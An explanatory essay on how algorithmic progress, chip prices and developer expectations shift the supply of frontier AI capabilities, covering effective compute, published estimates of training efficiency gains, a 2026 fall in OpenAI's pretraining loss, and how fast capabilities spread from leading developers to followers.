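# How algorithmic progress and developer expectations shift the supply of frontier AI capabilities

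## What is the supply of an AI capability, and what can shift it?

The supply of an AI capability describes who can produce it, who offers it, at what price and in what quantity. A capability here means something an AI system can do at a stated level, such as correctly answering 80% of the questions in a medical exam. Supply changes fast because developers find methods that need less computing, chipmakers sell hardware that does more arithmetic per dollar, and both decide well ahead how much to build, based on forecasts. Economists describe such changes using the supply curve and related concepts, most of which also apply to AI.

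### How developers make and sell a model

The best-known AI systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text a fragment at a time. A model begins as a huge set of arbitrary numbers. The developer then trains it, repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the output comes close to the examples in the data or scores well under some grading procedure. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access, while others release open-weight models (the industry often says "open-source"), whose weights anyone can download.

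Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Sellers usually charge for it by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of two large marketplaces for AI models, distinguishes creators, who train models, from inference providers, who operate the chips and sell the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI do both. Together AI runs open-weight models that other firms trained and competes mainly on speed and reliability.

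Training and inference both use compute, meaning arithmetic operations or the chips that perform them. A developer pays for a training run once, regardless of how many customers use the model, but pays for inference every time the model produces an answer. An advance that makes training cheaper may not reduce the cost of an answer.

Researchers mostly measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are imperfect because developers can tune a model to one without making it equally better at real work, and because good models soon reach the top of the scale, after which scores are not very informative. Still, a score gives "the same capability" a definite meaning, which is necessary for comparing prices or dates. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The public frontier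 counts only released models.

### Moving along the curve, and moving the curve

A supply curve shows how much of a good sellers would offer at each possible price if everything else stayed the same. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Shifts in Demand and Supply for Goods and Services* uses cars as an example. Manufacturers supply 18 million cars at a price of $20,000 each. If the price rises to $22,000, they supply 20 million, which is a movement along the curve. If steel gets cheaper instead, they supply more cars at every price, including 19.8 million at $20,000, so the whole curve shifts to the right.

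For AI, the quantity might be the number of tokens a day that all sellers together would offer from models reaching a certain score. A provider that switches on idle chips because customers will pay more is moving along the curve. A provider that finds a way to get twice as many answers from each chip has shifted it. The standard causes of a shift each have an AI counterpart:

- Technology: methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient in its use of compute over the period that *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) covers.
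- Input prices: an hour on one of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips went from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, which made every answer from a rented chip dearer to produce.
- Number of sellers: Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year.
- Sellers' expectations: Anthropic planned for tenfold growth, grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, and ran short of compute, as Fortune (2026) reported.
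- Government rules: since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits what developers there can train and serve.

Macmillan's textbook adds the weather and the prices of related goods to the factors that shift supply. Related prices matter a good deal for AI. In the textbook's example, country vets switched to treating cats and dogs as pet owners grew willing to pay more, which left farmers with fewer vets at any given fee. Companies can similarly move chips from one product to another. OpenAI dropped its video app Sora partly to free computing power for coding and business products, which reduced the supply of AI video even though the technology for making it had not gotten worse.

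Input prices have moved in both directions, because new chips provide more computation per dollar while existing chips have become more expensive to rent. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at release as its P100 had in 2016, but it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that an H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years before. By autumn, even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, according to market data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

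Demand for chips had exceeded what the factories could make. A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so higher prices could add few chips in the meantime. In the chip market, this was a movement along a very steep supply curve. For a company that rents chips to sell AI answers, the higher price of this input shifts its own supply curve to the left. Better algorithms shift that curve to the right. Both shifts can happen in the same month, which is one reason economists can rarely tell from a single price what has happened to supply.

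Expectations also work somewhat differently in AI than in the textbook case, where sellers who expect a higher price hold stock back, which cuts supply today. A refinery, for example, stores gasoline in spring to sell in summer. Computing time can't be stored and sold later. In AI, expectations mostly affect what firms build and when they train and release models. A data center takes one to two years to build and reserve, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explained in Fortune (2026), so today's capacity reflects forecasts of today's demand made a year or two ago.

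### Three questions in one word

The "supply" of an AI capability can mean whether the capability exists anywhere, who could produce it, or how much of it users can buy and at what price. These often change together and are easy to confuse, but they can also change separately.

In a hypothetical market with three developers, A can buy 100 units of training compute, B 30 and C 10. With current methods, a model that scores 80 on some benchmark takes 60 units to train, and a model that scores 90 takes 150. Only A can train the first model, and nobody can train the second. A has enough chips to sell a million answers a day from its model.

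Then someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third. A score of 80 now takes 20 units and a score of 90 takes 50. Developer A can now train the first model that scores 90. Developer B can now train a model that scores 80, but C still cannot. A's chips produce no more answers than before. But if B has enough chips for 200,000 answers a day, users can buy 20% more answers at the 80 level once B starts selling them. The last column of the table shows a different advance, which halves the chip time per answer but does not change the compute needed for training.

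| | Before | Training needs a third of the compute | Each answer needs half the chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone produce a score of 90? | No | Yes, A | No |
| Who can train a model that scores 80? | A | A and B | A |
| Answers a day available at a score of 80 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,000,000 |

The first advance brings a better model and another producer, but customers gain little from it. The second doubles what users can buy, though it doesn't help anyone train a model. The figures slightly overstate the gain from the first advance because they were calculated as if A keeps all its chips on the old model. If A moves them to the new model, answers at the 80 level might become scarcer for a while, unless A sells the better answers at the same price.

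Anthropic faced a similar situation in 2026. It had models that customers wanted, so the first two questions had clear answers, but the third was a problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company said in its filing that it was short of compute and that customers wanted more than it could serve.

### Effective compute

In the invented market, a better method did for developer A what a threefold increase in its training budget would have done. Researchers use this equivalence to put chips and ideas on one scale. In a newsletter essay on the subject, Epoch AI starts from a line on a graph: training compute runs along the bottom, capability up the side, and more compute buys more capability. A better method shifts the line to the left, because every level of capability now takes less compute. The size of that shift is the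 efficiency gain (a compute-equivalent gain, in the term some researchers prefer), and it gives the definition:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a base date

Suppose a developer trained a model in the base year with 10²⁵ operations. It later trains another with four times as many operations, using methods that need only a third of the compute for any given result. Physical compute has grown by a factor of 4 and efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 12 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that couldn't increase its physical compute would still get the threefold gain from better methods, and one that kept the old methods would still get the fourfold gain from more compute.

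Efficiency improves with cleaner or better-chosen training data as well as with better algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Researchers cannot easily separate the two effects with the usual measurements, and the term "algorithmic progress" commonly covers both.

The formula treats the efficiency gain as the same at every scale. If a method helps large training runs more than small ones, "three times as efficient" is only meaningful for a stated size of run. Applying one efficiency figure to the whole industry at a given date can also be badly misleading. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that techniques specific to particular developers create differences of up to 61 times in the compute required to reach a given capability. A ranking of developers by number of chips could therefore differ noticeably from a ranking by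 effective compute.

Effective compute describes training, so it is relevant to whether a capability exists and who could produce it. The number of answers users can buy depends on inference, which improves at its own pace.

### Where the curve fits badly

A supply curve applies only when sellers take the market price as given and decide how much to sell, as a wheat farmer does. A firm with few rivals chooses its price and quantity together, taking into account what customers will pay, so there is no fixed relation between the two for a supply curve to show.

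Few companies sell frontier AI, largely because compute and infrastructure cost so much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on them in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Frontier prices are also far above the cost of running the models. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

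Some of that is probably market power. But partner fees and marketing reduce the 85 cents to 66, and customers or investors have to cover at least $5.9 billion spent on training, research and internal use in the same half-year. Chip shortages also make the figure harder to interpret, because they push prices above running costs even in a competitive market.

The way sellers handled the shortage fits the textbook model less well. In that model, the price rises until buyers want no more than sellers have. In the spring of 2026, AI companies were competing for users and wary of raising prices, so they rationed use instead. Anthropic tightened its limits on use at peak hours. Customers then could not tell from the list price of a token whether they could buy as many as they wanted.

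A new AI seller can change what its rivals charge as well as adding to total output, whereas another cotton farmer would only add output. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, analyzes what happens when a cheap open-weight model enters the market. Customers who place a low value on the service switch to it, those who value it highly stay with the premium model, and the established firm does best by cutting prices for the customers in between.

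The standard supply and demand diagram fits models below the frontier better. Anyone with chips can serve an open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 providers competing to sell some of them, which pushed prices down as the diagram predicts. Closed models, whose creators control access, kept higher and steadier prices. The two kinds are not quite the same good, however. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark results but accounted for less than 30% of the tokens that customers bought, so buyers evidently care about something the benchmarks don't measure.

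The good itself also keeps changing. A pound of cotton was much the same in 2007 as in 1945, so an economist can draw both years on one diagram. But on OpenRouter, the marketplace that supplied most of the data for Demirer and colleagues, the leading model typically held first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models at the time of the study had existed ten months earlier. A supply curve for any one of them would quickly be out of date. To follow AI prices over a longer period, economists therefore use a quality-adjusted price, which tracks what a given benchmark score costs from year to year, whichever model supplies it.

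## How much do better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a given capability?

According to two detailed estimates, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of two to three every year between 2012 and 2023. The difference between the annual rates is small, but compounded over the whole period, one gives a reduction of about 3,400-fold and the other 22,000-fold. Both estimates are for large training runs, and the reduction for small ones may have been less than a hundredfold.

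### Compute-equivalent gain

Because a method may help large training runs more than small ones, Gundlach and colleagues, whose study comes up below, write the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of the old method's compute, C. It has to satisfy this condition:

new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as old method with compute C

"Method" here covers the network's design, the rule for adjusting its weights, the split of compute between model size and amount of data, and anything else that affects the outcome.

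The factor f by which a new method reduces the operations needed for a given performance can depend on how many the old method used. Suppose a developer used 10²⁴ operations to train a model with the old method, and the new method gets the same performance with 2 × 10²³. Then f(10²⁴) = 5. If a university lab used 10²⁰ operations with the old method and the new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹ to match it, then f(10²⁰) = 2.

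Performance in this research usually means loss rather than a benchmark score. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Loss is the average penalty for its predictions on text held back from training. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and better predictions lower it. Some loss, called the irreducible loss or the floor, always remains because nobody could predict every word a person will write.

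### The early estimates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to train an image recognition model to the performance of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019, the best methods needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet had, a halving about every 15 months.

Language models appear to have improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months, for a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. Over roughly the same period, the physical compute used to train leading models grew about ten-million-fold.

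Developers rarely retrain old models to help historians, so estimates like this one come from a statistical fit. In simplified form, the equation is:

loss = floor + k × (C × e^(gt))^(−a)

C is a model's training compute, t is the number of years since the base date, and g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The exponent a sets how steeply loss falls as compute grows, and k sets the overall level. Fitting the equation to all the models at once gives the best values of floor, k, a and g. The term in brackets is effective compute, assuming that efficiency grows at the same steady rate for training runs of every size.

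Compute and methods both improved almost every year, which makes their effects hard to separate in the fit. The fit depends on exceptions, such as a model trained with unusually little compute for its date, and the exceptions aren't random. If teams with weaker methods tend to compensate with more compute, extra compute will appear to help less than it does, and the fit will overstate how much of the overall improvement came from algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for bias of this general kind might lower the 2024 estimate about tenfold.

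### Adding up the individual improvements

Gundlach and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT, tried to identify the inventions that could explain a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed loss with and without each improvement.

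Most of the improvements helped very little. Newer activation functions (the simple operations that each unit applies to its input) and newer ways of representing word order helped slightly. The schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the network during training made almost no difference. Better normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range, helped more, as did a better optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments. Neither gave a twofold gain.

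The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain from all the changes together. Two changes may partly solve the same problem, in which case the second adds less. Multiplying gains reported in separate papers is therefore likely to overstate the total.

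Some changes were hard to test in this setup, so the team took figures from other research: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76. The estimate from historical models is about 290 times larger than this total for improvements identifiable at small scale.

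Savings have been larger at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

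The contest measures training time, however, so a change that uses the chips more fully counts even if it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Contestants can also tune everything to one small target. Some of their work does transfer to large models. Developers have used the Muon optimizer, one of the contest's contributions, to train large models including Kimi K2.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

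Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the effect of scale could explain the missing 290-fold gain. They trained three families of models at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens.

The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements helped about as much in larger runs as in smaller ones. The LSTM fell further behind as the runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

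This happens whenever loss falls more steeply with compute under the new method. Suppose that loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. Giving the new method C/f(C) and setting the two losses equal leads to:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, the power is one third, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A method with a gain of 10 at 10¹⁸ operations would, unchanged, have a gain of 100 at 10²¹ and 1,000 at 10²⁴.

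A change in how developers split compute between model size and training text also became more valuable with scale. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that, as compute increases, data should grow more slowly than the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that both should grow at the same rate. The two approaches give similar results in runs as small as the ones Kaplan's team studied, but the older one wastes more and more compute as runs get bigger.

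Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total, so two successive tenfold gains would each count for half.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
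| Changes whose value doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain. All the changes together amount to about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 estimate, a cumulative gap of 6.5-fold. Better data, better tokenization or many small inventions might explain the gap, or the exponents might be slightly wrong.

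The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 175 billion. The fits start at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 figure is for more than a million times that much compute. Small errors in an exponent matter a lot over that range, although the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the log gains when the team varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way. The 77-fold gap at 2017 compute is a partial check on the method, since the 2024 study attributed a 60-fold gain to the same transition. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated that gain at 20- to 50-fold.

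The comparison may also underestimate the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, most researchers considered the optimizer SGD inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the difference. The figure for rebalancing is also uncertain because it assumes that developers followed the 2020 recipe and then switched, and outsiders don't know which recipe was used for many models.

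The broad finding seems more reliable than the figure of 3,360. Some gains depend on scale, which an average across training runs of very different sizes does not show.

### Why the old method matters

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. The series' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

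The developer in this example hasn't invented anything since the first model in the series. All the apparent progress comes from larger training runs, which make the LSTM look worse by comparison each year. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a study that compares new models with an old baseline could easily count the effects of higher spending as steady algorithmic progress.

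This means that algorithmic progress can't fully substitute for chips. If the largest gains only appear in large runs, a shortage of chips or power would slow algorithmic progress too, whereas many forecasters assume that efficiency will improve at a constant yearly rate regardless of how much compute developers have. Good methods would be harder to find, because one that is excellent at 10²⁵ operations might look unremarkable, or even worse than the standard method, in a small test. Developers with small budgets would also benefit less than the leaders from the same published method.

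### Estimates from merged benchmark scores

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect how developers change a model afterwards, which now involves a lot of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Benchmarks do reflect those changes, but no single benchmark stays informative for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

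Their method gives each model m a capability C_m (here C stands for capability, not compute) and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b. It then assumes:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α_b describes how quickly scores on benchmark b rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met.

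On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which includes the effect of bigger training budgets. To isolate efficiency, researchers have to compare models of similar capability and measure how much their training compute fell over time. Ho and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies did, but their results are broadly consistent with those studies.

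One would expect a higher figure if improvements after pretraining matter. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer, so part of that gain shifts compute from training to inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when these models appeared. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived in the same few months, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the acceleration.

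A single capability score is also a simplification, because two models with the same score may be good at different things. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A model that reaches the same score as another with less compute may therefore be better at one skill and worse at another.

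### Catching up with an old score

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's score. Frontier progress is the gain from new methods in the largest training runs, where developers are trying to beat every existing score. The two rates would be the same if new methods multiplied efficiency equally at every scale and for every purpose.

They can differ because a developer who is catching up has help the first developer lacked. The clearest example is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A small model can learn skills from a large model's worked answers with far less computing than from raw text, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. The later developer also knows that the score is achievable and roughly how to reach it, and can concentrate on the abilities the benchmark tests.

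Aaron Scher suggested in 2025 that catch-up progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a score that took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take less than 2 × 10²³ a year later. The estimates from pretraining loss are all much lower.

There are several reasons to doubt that such a number describes better algorithms:

- The training compute of a distilled model usually leaves out the compute that trained its teacher. Without the teacher, the cheap model might not exist.
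- A small model tuned to well-known benchmarks may match the older model's score but not its usefulness.
- The first model to reach a score was rarely an economical way of reaching it. Its developer wanted the best model it could get, while the later developer may have wanted the cheapest one that was good enough.
- A model that reasons at length can match an older one with less training by spending more compute on every answer.

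These objections weaken the 60-fold figure more as a measure of research progress than as a measure of supply. A company that wants last year's capability doesn't mind if its model learned from a better one. But the company can't assume that the frontier is moving at the same speed, and catch-up that relies on distillation would slow if the leading developers stopped producing better models to learn from or kept their models' outputs private.

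Gundlach and colleagues' result implies the opposite, with larger gains at the frontier than in small runs. The two findings are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments trained models from scratch on ordinary text, without distillation or reinforcement learning. Small models may have gained little from better network designs but a lot from larger models, through methods such as distillation.

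### The sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a measure of pretraining progress that leading developers rarely publish. OpenAI, which calls the loss log-perplexity, measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics that earlier models had failed to solve.

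In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

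Constant growth in effective compute wouldn't produce this pattern. The curve should flatten, because under the usual power law each tenfold increase in effective compute reduces loss by less than the previous one did. If the measurements are sound, OpenAI's effective compute must have grown much faster in 2026 than before.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, contains a less dramatic version of this explanation. According to gw, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing capacity it previously couldn't use well. The blogger thezvi likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed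 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart.

If a backlog explains the jump, the rate since February is a poor guide to future years, and an average over the whole period may be better. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and OpenAI's publication in November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's earlier rate but about a quarter of the later one.

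Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and loss per token depends on token length. The code sample is also small. A result from Microsoft is one reason not to dismiss the data. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokens and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the low losses harder to explain as a peculiarity of OpenAI's training data.

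In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll's report on METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. Still, if a new method available to everyone had caused the acceleration, the two curves would probably bend more alike.

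Benchmark scores didn't jump at the same time, either on METR's own capability index or on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different numerical scale. The Epoch index had risen steadily through the years when loss was flat. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts OpenAI's o3 at 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 that December. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so one model can improve on benchmarks by reasoning better at length and another by predicting text better.

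Kaplan's comparisons indicate that a developer can make large gains in capability that don't show up in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876 against about 0.90, yet scored 137, below o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Developers can probably also reduce loss in ways that benchmarks are slow to reflect.

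Turning the fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing the floor, which OpenAI says it doesn't know. Suppose loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for their small Transformers. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 7 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 130 times if it is 0.5. To find the contribution of better methods and data, one would also have to divide this gain by the growth in physical compute, but OpenAI's publication doesn't include the compute used for each model. For Anthropic, Kaplan gave only a rough upper limit, saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less.

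## Do better algorithms help the leading developers or the followers more?

A method that makes training cheaper for everyone lets followers match the leaders' existing models and lets leaders train better ones. If all developers benefit equally and keep their budgets constant, each follower stays the same number of years behind. In practice, leaders have raised their budgets faster than followers and kept some methods private, which lengthens the delay. Followers can shorten it by learning from the leaders' models. A lead can also grow when measured in years while it shrinks when measured in test scores.

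### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute, and compute produces performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the number of dollars invested in training compute, f_h gives the number of operations this money buys, and f_a gives the performance p that a model reaches with that many operations. Cheaper or faster chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so both raise the performance available for a given investment.

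The consequences are easiest to see with constant growth rates. Suppose that each year a dollar buys h times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth a times as much. After t years, i dollars provide this much effective compute:

E = k × i × (a × h)^t

The constant k is the number of operations a dollar bought at the start. Performance depends only on E, so the investment needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of a × h every year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer's performance rises even if its investment stays constant, because its effective compute grows by a factor of a × h every year.

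If algorithms improve 3-fold and hardware 1.4-fold a year, a × h is 4.2. A capability that initially costs $1 billion to train will cost $100 million after ln 10 / ln 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years and $1 million after ln 1,000 / ln 4.2 ≈ 4.8 years. The table shows the effective compute of three developers with constant budgets, in units of what $1 billion buys at the start.

| Budget for a training run | At the start | After 1.6 years | After 4.8 years |
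|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| $100 million | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| $1 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

By the time the $100 million developer can train the original capability, the leader has ten times the effective compute needed to train it. At a given rate of progress, both the delays and the ratios between the developers' effective compute stay constant. Faster progress would shorten the delays. If a × h were 10, the $100 million developer would follow after one year, still with a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

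In some past cases, training costs have fallen at close to the assumed rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

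### How much more computing a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by inflation-adjusted spending on them. The estimate uses the chips' specified peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach.

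Hardware performance per dollar improved only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With algorithms still improving 3-fold a year, the $100 million developer in the example would wait 2.0 years at the slow hardware rate and 1.3 years at the fast one.

Developers also get different amounts of computing for their money. Google's TPU v6e chip provides about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, by Epoch AI's figures. This is partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays its manufacturing partners a lower margin than Nvidia charges. A smaller developer that rents the same chip also pays Google's margin. Developers who rented older Nvidia chips paid more in 2026, so f_h got worse for them for a while.

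### When the leader's budget grows

Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets, then relax this because leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others. Suppose the leader's budget starts at L and grows by a factor of g every year while the follower's stays at F. A capability that the leader first reaches in year s then reaches the follower after a delay of:

delay = (ln(L/F) + s × ln g) / ln(a × h)

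The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, which implies that the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. After two years, the leader in the example spends about $13 billion on a training run. The $100 million developer needs another 3.4 years to match that model, compared with 1.6 years for the model the leader trained at the start.

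The leader's extra spending puts it further ahead, but the $100 million developer still reaches the original capability after 1.6 years. A government worried about a particular dangerous capability would therefore have no extra time to prepare for its spread.

Growth like this can't last, because a budget of $1 billion would pass $1 trillion in under six years. Once the leader's spending levels off, the delay stops growing, and it shrinks if the followers' budgets keep growing.

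### When developers don't have the same methods

The basic model also assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrecy to widen the leaders' advantage, and methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and researchers changing jobs.

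Catch-up progress, helped by distillation, benefits followers more. Aaron Scher's estimate of 60-fold a year comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of these rates, and the median was 16-fold a year.

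The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the average isn't very informative. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and the same median. For the following year, he expected a rate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

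The next table shows how long a capability first trained for $1 billion takes to reach each follower if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and the followers' algorithms improve at different rates.

| Followers' algorithmic progress | $100 million developer | $1 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 3.1 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold a year | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 16-fold a year | 0.7 years | 2.2 years |

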